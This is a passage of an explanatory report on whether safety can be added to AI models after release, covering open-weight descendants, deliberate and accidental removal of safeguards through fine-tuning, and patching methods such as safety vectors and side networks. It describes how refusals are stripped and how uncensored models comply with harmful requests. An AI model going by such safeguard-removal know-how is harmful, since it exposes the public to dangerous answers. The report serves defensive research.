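# Can safety be retrofitted onto AI models already in wide use?

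## What would it mean to make a released model safer?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people then adapt to many uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and ones that anybody can download, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama. Developers test these models before release, but some dangers show only once the public has them. A model might give out instructions it should have withheld, or encourage a distressed person to self-harm. By the time this is discovered, millions of people may be using the model, and some may have their own altered copies. Retrofitting safety means making a model less dangerous after its release. The developer can train it further, try to remove some of its knowledge, put filters around it, or withdraw it. The alternative is to build safety in earlier, during the main training run, but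 that helps only future models.

The term "foundation model" dates from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, who wanted a name for something unfinished that many other things are built on. They also warned that every adapted model inherits the foundation's defects. These defects are harder to repair after release because each new copy includes them automatically, whereas a repair made six months later reaches only the copies that somebody updates.

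### From one set of weights to many copies

A model is a file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights a little whenever its output is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the process into two main stages. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns most of what it knows at this stage. Post-training, which takes much less computing, then makes the model usable by teaching it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

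Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a government might fine-tune one on a language that the developer neglected. Developers also use fine-tuning in post-training to teach a model to refuse some requests, and the same technique can remove those refusals. A model made from another is called its descendant. People can make descendants by fine-tuning a model, merging the weights of two models, compressing a model to fit a smaller computer, or editing the weights directly, and they can then make further descendants from the results.

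So a promise to fix "the model" leaves open which copies will change. For this purpose there are three kinds.

The simplest kind of hosted copy runs on the developer's own servers, and people reach it through an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Only the developer has the weights, and it can replace them overnight or add a filter that every request must pass.

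Other copies on those servers belong, in a way, to customers. A customer uploads training examples, the developer fine-tunes a version on them, and the customer uses the result without ever holding its weights. The developer still decides whether that version runs, and OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models. Repair is harder than shutdown because the customer's version has its own changes to the weights, so new safety training on the base model does not reach it. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base model or find a way to transfer the repair. A filter in front of the server would cover both the base model and the customers' versions. OpenAI is ending the option of repeating the fine-tuning. From January 6, 2027, existing customers can create no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, though their old versions will keep running until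 the base model is retired.

A hosted model can run on more than one company's servers, so a fix may need two companies to act. OpenAI will remove the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its API on January 14, 2027, but Microsoft, which hosts fine-tuned versions of the same model for its own customers, lists their retirement date as March 31, 2027.

The last kind of copy is the downloaded one, along with any models built from it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and change. They can release a fix by posting a new file online. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the fix works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, which nothing guarantees. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that faces this problem with its own open-weight models, produced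 the framework jointly.

### Declining and being unable

A model might refuse to give a harmful answer, or it might lack the knowledge to give one. The difference hardly shows in ordinary conversation, since the user gets nothing useful either way. But if the model only refuses, it still has the knowledge, and someone can extract it with a prompt designed to get around the refusal (a jailbreak) or with a little fine-tuning.

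A model's refusals are a poor guide to what it could do if someone removed its safeguards, especially if the model is large. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after removing their safeguards and found that the gap in dangerous ability widens as models grow.

There is also an in-between condition, in which a model keeps harmful knowledge but struggles to give it in an answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) located a very small set of weights that a model needs to produce harmful answers, and set them to zero. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under jailbreaks and even when the researchers had also disabled the model's ability to refuse. The model often produced incoherent text instead, but it could still recognise a harmful request and explain the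 risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the old behaviour. A tester who saw only the incoherent text might well have reported that the knowledge was gone.

It is hard to make a model truly unable to do something after it has been trained, because nobody can find one fact among the weights and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, two aims that people often confuse. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without that document. But because models generalise, the new one may still infer much the same content from the rest of its training data.

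Whether a model is unable to do something also depends on what the user supplies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them well once the experimenters gave it a relevant text. A model that can search the web can find such a text itself, and someone with the weights can train it on the missing material. "Unable" is therefore best read as "unable without a good deal of outside help". That is still useful, because an attacker who must supply the knowledge has a harder job than one who only has to switch off a refusal.

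### Four tests for a fix

Any proposed fix can then face the same four tests: effect, reach, durability and cost.

A fix's effect is the share of harmful answers it stops in copies that have it. This figure means little unless we also know how hard testers tried to get harmful answers, because a fix that stops nearly all of them when users ask plainly may stop far fewer when users try jailbreaks.

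Reach is the share of running copies that receive the fix. Weighting copies by how much people use them makes sense because one hosted model can serve millions of people, while a downloaded file may go unused.

Durability is the effort that someone needs to undo the fix. Researchers usually count it in steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. A high count can make a fix look more durable than it is. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether obtaining suitable training data would slow an attacker down more than the computing does. They also report that safeguards which survive one kind of tampering can fail against another. Durability should therefore be reported as the least effort that any tested attack needed, though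 someone may later find an attack that needs less.

A safety fix can be expensive, make the model less capable, or cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues found that their own intervention made models refuse some innocent questions about personal finance. A fix with a serious drawback of this kind also tends to reach fewer copies of the model, because people who run their own have little reason to install an update that makes it worse at their work.

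A fix can do very well on some tests and fail another outright. For example, a filter that reads every answer and blocks the dangerous ones may have a strong effect, full reach and decent durability on a hosted model, because users cannot tamper with it. If the same filter is released with downloadable weights, it has no durability against a hostile user, who can choose not to run it. It would still be useful to a small company that wants to keep its customer-service bot from giving dangerous answers. A claim that a method "works" is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which copies it works on and against whom.

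### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous answers and issues a fix. In this example, with invented numbers, hosted copies account for 60% of use. They all get the fix, which stops 95% of their harmful answers. People who downloaded the model and mean no harm account for another 30% of use. A fifth of them install a version of the fix that stops 80% of harmful answers. The remaining 10% of use is on copies that people have altered to remove safeguards, and none of these get the fix.

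| Copies | Share of use | Share that gets the fix | Harmful answers stopped where installed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 60% | 100% | 95% | 57.0% |
| Downloaded, cooperative | 30% | 20% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Downloaded, altered | 10% | 0% | n/a | 0.0% |
| All | 100% | | | 61.8% |

Each contribution is the product of the three figures before it, and the contributions add up to an overall protection of 57 + 4.8 + 0 = 61.8%. If harmful answers were spread evenly across all use, the fix would prevent about 618 of every 1,000.

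Of the other 382, 30 come from hosted copies, 100 from altered copies, and 252 from well-meaning downloaders. Raising the fix's effect on the developer's own servers from 95% to 99% would add only 2.4 percentage points, while persuading another fifth of the well-meaning downloaders to install the existing fix would add 4.8. On these numbers, adoption is the bigger problem, and it depends as much on convenience and trust as on machine learning.

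The even spread is a strong assumption, because people who alter a model to remove its safeguards probably ask for harmful things more often than other people do. Suppose altered copies produced half of all harmful answers, and hosted and cooperative copies produced the other half in the same two-to-one ratio as before. The same fix would then prevent only about 34% of harmful answers.

### The average and the weakest copy

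The kind of harm determines whether an average like 61.8% is the right measure. Tse and colleagues distinguish accidents from misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot about medication and gets a dangerous answer did not go looking for one, and was using whichever copy an employer, an app or a search result happened to supply. The average is the right measure for accidents like this because every fixed copy spares some people harm, so a fix that reaches 60% of use is much better than none.

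A person who wants the harmful answer behaves differently, because they can choose which copy of the model to use. If one usable copy has no safeguards, the protection on the others won't stop them. In the example, it makes no difference to such a person whether the hosted fix stops 95% or 99.9% of harmful answers, since the altered copies stop none. Protection against deliberate misuse therefore depends on the weakest copy within reach. Some people already choose models this way. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, explains that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because the models run offline on the user's own device, where others have little or no opportunity to moderate or detect what is produced.

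The least protected copy of a model matters only to people who can get it and run it, and many can't. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that websites significantly hinder casual misusers when they take down a dangerous model, even though determined ones will find it elsewhere. The largest open models also require powerful hardware and expertise, from which Tse and colleagues infer that the risk from frontier open weights lies mostly with well-resourced actors. Sometimes the unprotected copy is also less capable, so a misuser has to choose between capability and freedom from safeguards.

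But skill is a weaker barrier than it looks because, as Tse and colleagues themselves point out, one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. After that, the public is protected by the effort needed to find and run an altered copy, which may be far less than the effort needed to make one. Laboratory durability figures measure the effort of making a copy, so they matter most before the first stripped copy appears and much less afterwards.

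### Why open weights are the hard case

Casper and colleagues give the general argument for treating open weights as a separate problem. They base it on three facts about what happens once weights are public.

Anyone can alter a released model. A person who runs it can easily disable external safeguards, such as filters, and can remove safeguards in the weights by fine-tuning. According to one account, developers have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. By the same account, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make removing them sufficiently laborious.

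A developer also can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. It can take the file off a website, but existing copies keep working. When a GPT-4o update turned out badly in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

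Finally, no one can monitor open weights centrally. A company that runs a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Releasing the weights removes these controls, along with most of the information that the arithmetic above requires. A download count measures how often people fetched a file, but it is little help in working out how many copies are running, who has altered them, or how many received the fix. Somebody therefore has to estimate an open model's reach, which the developer could measure if the model were hosted, and the estimate usually relies on what is visible on public websites.

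The contrast with hosted models is less sharp than this suggests. Hosted models can also be jailbroken, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Openness also helps with repair in some ways. Outsiders can inspect the weights, find flaws the developer missed and build fixes without asking permission. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. None of this brings back the altered copies, but it does let people other than the developer work on making the model safer. For the cooperative 30% in the example, a good fix from an outsider helps as much as one from the developer.

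## What happens to a model's safety once others have copied and fine-tuned it?

A fix for an open-weight model has to reach the model's descendants as well as the file its developer published, and popular models have many descendants. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its site and noted that users were increasingly making descendants. By August it had counted 151,448 descendants of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's open models, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. The ratios in that passage imply about 58,000 descendants of Meta's models, including some 32,000 of Llama.

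Qwen gained 180 to 210 descendants a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, at least a quarter of the family appeared in those months. A developer who had tested every Qwen descendant at the start of 2026 would have had about 40,000 more to test by August.

Alibaba's own total is twice as high. It told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 descendants. Two totals can differ this much and both be right, because people count different things. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), for example, leaves out models with five downloads or fewer and copies that someone has only repackaged to run on a home computer. Those repackaged copies matter for a safety fix because people run them.

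### The family tree

Many modified copies of a model are themselves copied and modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Five fine-tuned versions and thirteen compressed copies came directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants, so the remaining 128 models all trace back to those two. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The map includes only the links that uploaders recorded, so the real families are larger.

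Information gets lost as models are copied and fine-tuned. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's documentation is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived directly from it, and that about 30% of descendants have documentation with wording typical of automatically generated text. In 15% of the cases they examined where one model was derived from another, the licence changed, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a descendant to pass on the terms too, yet many Gemma descendants carry standard open-source licences without that condition. A developer who put a safety warning in the documentation, or a duty to install updates in the licence, couldn't count on either reaching the third generation of models.

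Some people also download models from middlemen who repackage other people's work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, found that three groups specialising in this accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. Someone who gets a model this way can install a repaired version only after the middleman has converted it.

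### Deliberate removal

Some descendants are deliberately made less safe. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the largest keyword survey of these models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models with words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or "unsafe" in their names, tags or descriptions. After excluding models that don't generate text, Sokhansanj had 8,608 repositories as of September 9, 2025, each usually holding one model. The search missed any model whose maker didn't mention the change. It may also have included some models that weren't made less safe, because "roleplay" was among the search terms.

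Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts asked for things like election disinformation and help with crimes, and all but three were plain requests with no attempt at a jailbreak. On average, the unmodified models complied at least partly with 19.2% of the prompts, and the modified models with 80.0%. The gap was widest for harmful instructions such as phishing scripts, where unmodified models almost never complied and modified ones did so more than 75% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj on all but one about whether the model had complied.

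Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family instead of choosing the 20 at random, so 80% is not an estimate for all 8,608. But Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports similar results from a smaller test in CTC Sentinel (2026). Two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism, again without jailbreaks.

It is less clear whether making these models compliant also made them less capable. Sokhansanj thinks it need not, because only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense. This is weak evidence, since a model can write fluent sentences and still have become worse at chemistry. Hadley reports that removing safeguards can measurably degrade a model, and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest ones. Size didn't predict compliance in Sokhansanj's test, where a model with 14 billion weights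 came sixth out of the 20. The most common size in the full collection was about 8 billion. Models of that size fit on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, so the cost of hardware offers little protection.

The number of such models has grown quickly. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by WYSU, Huo Jingnan reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 models in 2024 whose makers had removed refusals by editing the weights, and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Huo attributes the rise partly to new tools that let people do in minutes what once took an expert. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. These totals are lower than Sokhansanj's earlier 8,608 because they cover fewer labels, so they don't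 indicate a decline.

The several thousand models with safeguards deliberately removed are a small share of the 2 million total. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the modified models together, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. So deliberate removal probably has little effect on the average safety of open models in use, though anyone looking for a model that won't refuse now has thousands to choose from.

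### Accidental erosion

Other developers weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Someone who fine-tunes a chatbot to summarise contracts may make it more likely to help with phishing, even if the training examples contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a clearly harmful answer rose from under 1% to about 16%.

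Researchers offered two explanations in 2024. One is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). These words matter because a model writes roughly a word at a time, choosing each one in light of those before it. An answer that begins with "I can't help with that" tends to continue as a refusal, but if it begins with the first step of a harmful recipe, the safety training does much less to steer it back.

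A hypothetical example shows why this makes refusals fragile. Suppose that after safety training, a model has a 1% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request by complying, and a 95% chance of completing the harmful answer once it has opened that way. The chance of a full harmful answer is then 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95%. If someone fine-tunes the model on thousands of examples in which the answer starts immediately, and this raises the chance of a compliant opening to 20%, the chance of a full harmful answer rises to 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. The fine-tuning has made the model readier to start answering without teaching it anything about harmful subjects.

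The other explanation is that safety and ordinary tasks share weights, and fine-tuning does nothing to preserve refusals if none of the new examples calls for one. Wei, Huang and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) that only about 3% of a model's weights were critical to its safety but not needed for its general usefulness. With so few weights involved, a small change to them could do a lot of damage. But overlap can't fully explain the damage, because fine-tuning could still break the model's safety when the researchers held those weights fixed.

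The two accounts are compatible, and neither implies that every fine-tuned model becomes unsafe. But they suggest that a developer who tests a model only on its new skill, such as summarising contracts, will miss any damage to its safety, because the model may still perform that skill well.

A more recent measurement shows how hard it is to tell from test results alone whether fine-tuning has eroded a model's safety. One of Sokhansanj's five unmodified models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on answers from its own much larger R1. DeepSeek wasn't trying to remove refusals, yet the model complied with 39% of the unsafe prompts. The other four averaged about 14%, and none exceeded 18%. Erosion could explain the gap, but the Qwen model may have had few refusals to lose, because DeepSeek started from the pretrained version,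 not the one that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The same problem affects counts of unsafe models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face without proper safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral had released without them. The count therefore includes models that never had safeguards to remove.

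The cause matters for a repair. A company that weakened a model's refusals by accident would probably want a fix, unlike people who removed them on purpose. But someone would have to tell the company about the problem, and the fix would have to leave the model able to do the work it was fine-tuned for.

### Why a repaired base model leaves its descendants as they were

If a model has weights B and someone's fine-tuning changes them by T, the fine-tuned model has weights B + T. When the original developer publishes a repaired version, B′, the fine-tuned model is still B + T, because its maker saved the sum as a separate file when training ended. As with customers' versions of a hosted model, the usual remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning on B′, but here everyone who uses the fine-tuned model must also download the new version.

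Adapters are a partial exception. An adapter is a small file that holds only T, and software combines it with the base model when the program starts. If the developer replaced the base model's file under the same name, anyone who then downloaded it would get the repair. But the adapter's maker trained it with the old weights, so it may work less well with the new ones. Developers also often release an improved model under a new name, while the adapter's settings still point to the old one.

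A file of weights contains no program that could check its maker's server for updates, as a phone or a web browser does. Hugging Face records the name of a model's parent if the uploader supplies it. Researchers can use these records to draw family trees of models, but the records don't send anything to the people running them. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified had also spread to five other platforms.

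Each generation adds another person who has to pass on a repair to the base model. If half of the makers at each step did so, the repair would reach half of the base model's direct descendants, a quarter of the second generation, about 6% of the fourth and about one in a thousand models in the tenth.

It is unclear whether half is too high or too low, because there seems to be no published measurement of how often downstream developers rebuild an existing model on a newer version of its base. The closest evidence is about new projects. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of new descendants fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's rose to 69%. So people starting new projects do switch to newer families fairly quickly, but this is little evidence of whether they also rebuild their old models.

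The remaining 11% is informative because Meta had released few new models in the preceding year, so many of the people building on Llama in early 2026 must have been starting from fairly old weights. Users of hosted models had moved on faster. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Llama's share of open-model use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, at least among the ten most-used models for which Lambert and Brand had data. Hosted users probably moved faster partly because switching to another hosted model may take one line of code, whereas rebuilding a fine-tuned model means training and testing it again.

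Download figures don't reliably show how much a model is used. Longpre and colleagues found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, but they attribute these to outdated software that fetches the files automatically without really using them. Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, run it on a large scale and never return to the public version, which would count as a single download.

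### Inherited weaknesses

Bommasani and colleagues warn that adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. This should hold best for compressed copies, whose weights are nearly the same as the original's. Fine-tuning changes a model more, but mainly in ways that help with the new examples. If those examples are unrelated to a particular flaw, there's no strong reason to expect the flaw to disappear.

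Work by Lin and colleagues gives this some support. They couldn't test every model, so they built a program that infers whether a model lacks safeguards from its relatives, its training data and its written description. The program started from 1,218 models they had already labelled as lacking safeguards. They tested 84 models chosen at random from the final list, and all 84 lacked safeguards. Looking at a model's relatives evidently helps to find unsafe models, although the written descriptions also contributed to this result.

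A parent model's strengths are harder to trace in its modified copies. In Sokhansanj's test, the modified Llama models were among the least compliant of the 20, which would fit with their having kept some of the original Llama's firm refusals. But the unmodified Qwen models refused even more often than Llama did, and some modified Qwen models were among the most compliant. How often a parent model refuses is therefore a poor guide to how a copy will behave once somebody has set out to remove its refusals.

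Neither study followed a single flaw through a family, for example by trying a jailbreak that works on a base model on hundreds of its descendants. Without such a test, a developer who discovers a weakness should assume that descendants have it too, but can't say how many do. Checking them all would be slow. Lin and colleagues report that installing one model takes ten minutes or more, so a single machine would need nearly three years just to install the Qwen descendants that Hugging Face counted. It makes sense to begin with models that have many descendants of their own, such as the two Granite models from which 128 others came.

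## Can one patch repair many fine-tuned descendants?

Repeating a model's fine-tuning on a repaired base requires the original training data and somebody willing to do the work. With patching, the developer or anyone else instead works out once which change makes the base model safer, and the people who run its descendants add the same change to theirs. One file might then repair thousands of models. A person running a fifth-generation descendant could also install the patch directly instead of waiting for the makers of the previous four generations to rebuild their models.

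### The safety vector

The simplest patch comes from subtraction. Take a safe version of the base model and a less safe version of the same model, and subtract the second set of weights from the first, one number at a time. The result is a safety vector. To use it, add a multiple of it to the descendant:

patched weights = fine-tuned weights + λ × (safe weights − less safe weights)

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose.

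In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), Bhardwaj, Do and Poria tried this with Meta's Llama 2 chat model. To create a less safe version to subtract, they fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removed its refusals and left most of its other abilities in place. Subtracting the model from before Meta's chat training would not have isolated safety, because that training had made the model more helpful as well as safer.

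They then fine-tuned five descendants: three to follow instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, one to write code and one to solve maths problems. They added half of the safety vector to each. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% on average when the fine-tuning had used small adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% when it had changed all the weights. The descendants kept most of their new skills.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reason that the same vector can work for both a Hindi chatbot and a maths model because fine-tuning adds both a new skill and a shift away from safety to the weights. The skill differs from one descendant to the next, but they assume that the shift always runs in the same direction, so one correction can oppose it. If the correction is the same size as the shift, the two cancel.

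### Choosing the dose

A model with only two weights can show what can go wrong. Suppose it refuses 25% of harmful requests for each unit of its first weight, up to 100%, and solves 30% of maths problems for each unit of its second. The base model has weights (4, 1), so it refuses all harmful requests and solves 30% of maths problems. A company fine-tunes it on maths and gets (2, 3), which solves 90% but refuses only half of harmful requests.

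The developer makes a less safe version of the base, with weights (2, 1.4). The safety vector is therefore (4 − 2, 1 − 1.4) = (2, −0.4).

| Dose λ | Patched weights | Harmful requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | (3, 2.8) | 75% | 84% |
| 1 | (4, 2.6) | 100% | 78% |
| 2 | (6, 2.2) | 100% | 66% |

Applying the patch at full strength restores every refusal but lowers the maths score by 12 points. Doubling the strength lowers the score by another 12 points with no further benefit. All of the damage comes from the −0.4, the part of the vector that changes a weight the company was using for something else. If that number were zero, the patch wouldn't lower the maths score. Real models have billions of weights and don't respond linearly, but most later methods are in effect searching for a patch that changes such weights less.

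In real models the damage can be severe. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied the same safety vector at the same doses to two descendants, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on summarising dialogue. As the dose increased, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the second model's summarisation score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. They used two models because a company that hosts thousands of customers' models would like to apply one dose to all of them. A dose strong enough to fix the least safe model would ruin the others' performance on their own tasks.

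### Why the base has to match

Each number in a safety vector adjusts one particular weight, and the role of that weight depends on how training happened to go. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to alter their roles, so a vector computed on the base model still adjusts the right weights in its descendants. In a separately trained model, the weight in the same position has an unrelated role, even if the two models have the same size and shape.

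This limits how many models one patch can repair. Qwen includes many base models of different sizes and generations, and each would need its own patch. An operator also has to know which base a model came from, and uploaders don't always record it.

### Finding a patch that does less damage

An operator who has no safety vector can average the descendant with its own base:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

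Here a larger λ means less repair. The formula is equivalent to adding a safety vector, (1 − λ) × (base − fine-tuned), to the descendant. The descendant serves as the less safe version, so nobody has to collect harmful examples. But averaging undoes the new skill along with the damage. At λ = 0.5 in the two-weight model, averaging gives weights of (3, 2), and the resulting model refuses 75% of harmful requests but solves only 60% of the problems.

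Real models are damaged less than this. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on conversations between patients and doctors, after which it complied with 38.9% of the harmful requests in one test. Averaging cut this to 4.1%, and the model's score on medical questions stayed at 0.57, against 0.52 for the base. Apparently the model could lose much of the change in its weights and still do what it had learned. But the score only measures how closely an answer resembles a doctor's, so the advice could get worse without lowering it. Farn and colleagues found the best balance at a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. They tested only small models, none of them fine-tuned on harmful data.

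Another approach is to change fewer weights. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues first build an exaggeratedly safe reference model by taking the difference between a weakly and a strongly safety-trained version and going further in the same direction. They then identify the 20% of its neurons that matter most for safety, and copy their values into the descendant in the layers where those neurons have drifted furthest. In a model fine-tuned on maths problems with 5% harmful examples mixed in, this reduced harmful answers from 53.2% to 15.4% and raised maths accuracy from 51.0% to 55.6%. An older method that corrects whole layers left harmful answers at 45.0% and cut accuracy to 27.2%.

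However, the donor model's safety training limits how much a transplant can help. When Yi and colleagues used a donor with only the most basic kind of safety training, the share of harmful answers fell only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

Li and colleagues still add a patch, but they train it instead of obtaining it by subtraction. Their method, TRACE, starts with a copy of the base model and repeats two steps. The first fine-tunes the copy briefly on harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it slightly less safe. The second freezes the copy and adjusts the patch until the two together refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks. The copy becomes less safe with each round, so the patch has to work on both light and heavy damage. The result is one small adapter per base model, which can be added to any descendant at a fixed strength.

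Training the patch on heavy damage seems to matter a great deal. The older safety vector restored safe answers to 99% on a Llama model that a simulated customer had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, but to only 15% with a different set of 500 examples and 8% with a third set of 1,000. TRACE reached 100% on all three. Where customers had mixed harmful examples into ordinary task data, TRACE kept at least 94% of answers safe, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models'. Replacing the old vector with the TRACE patch, while keeping the old rule for adding it, improved the worst trade-off from 74.4% safety and a 6.3% summary score to 97.8% and 46.3%. The older method's weakness therefore came mostly from its vector and much less from the idea of adding one.

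These are the best figures for any patch that changes a descendant's weights, but the main tests measured usefulness on summaries, database queries and school maths, where few requests sound dangerous. A patch that made a model refuse every question about medication could score just as well on these tests. Li and colleagues leave such borderline cases to future work.

### Adjusting the dose for each layer

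Using one λ for the whole model is crude, since a layer that matters for refusals may need a larger value than one that mostly does maths. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety adapter once per base model and removes it from layers that respond little to harmful prompts. It then uses a few safety examples to tune one number per remaining layer for each descendant.

The test covered five models, each fine-tuned on four tasks. The original models gave harmful answers to 32.2% of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning raised that rate to 39.9%, and the patch lowered it to 28.4%, which is below the original rate but still more than a quarter of the prompts. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%.

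Little of this improvement came from tuning the doses separately. On one Qwen model, harmful answers fell from 49.6% to about 36.0% with every dose fixed at 1, and to 34.6% with tuned doses. This should help the patch reach more models, because an operator could install the fixed-dose version without collecting any safety examples and get about nine-tenths of the benefit.

The measured rates of harmful answers depend heavily on the grader. Wang and colleagues used a specialised moderation model for their main results. When they gave a sample of answers from the same Qwen model to a different AI grader, it counted 80 harmful answers in 2,400 before patching and 11 after, or about 3% and 0.5%. Both graders showed an improvement, but comparing percentages across studies is risky.

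### Patches that leave the weights alone

Some methods avoid damaging a descendant's weights by leaving them unchanged. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network that reads the descendant's internal activity as it processes a prompt. If the side network scores the prompt as harmful, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the descendant answers exactly as before.

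A side network trained for one descendant might not suit another, so the researchers trained a second network to produce side networks. It uses a descendant's average internal activity on 50 sample prompts to generate all the weights for a side network, with no further training. They tested it on 12 fine-tuned versions of a Llama model and 12 of a Qwen model, none of which had been used in its training. Average rates of harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%. The side network adds 3–4% to the model's size.

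With the side network, average task accuracy on Llama fell from 69.3% to 68.5%. A rival method that briefly retrains each descendant on a single safety example lowered it to 54.0%, and one descendant's score on science questions dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%. Aliev and colleagues also compared their method with Llama Guard 4, Meta's separate model for screening prompts, which missed 6.5% and 6.7% of harmful prompts on two tests where the side network missed almost none. This supports fitting the screen to the model, but they first had to make 18 descendants of each base model and train a side network for every one.

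A still smaller patch goes in front of the prompt. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) add 50 more lists to the start of every prompt. These don't correspond to real words, and training adjusts them until the model answers more like a safer one. This prefix adds 0.003% to the parameter count of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It cut a toxicity score by 69%, compared with 73% for an ordinary adapter 200 times as large. Making the prefix requires only sample answers from the safer model, which can belong to a different model family.

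Arif and colleagues imagine a vendor sending out such files between major releases, as software companies do. The comparison fails when a model has two flaws to fix. A prefix for toxicity lowered the rate of toxic output on one difficult test from 100% to 43%, but when they averaged it with a prefix for gender bias, the rate went back to 100%. Their best compromise was to train one prefix on both problems in turn, which gave 58%. So a vendor that finds a new flaw each month may have to retrain the whole patch each time and check that the old repairs still hold. Arif and colleagues trained each prefix for the model that would use it, so their results are weak evidence about whether one patch can repair many descendants.

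### An audit of public descendants

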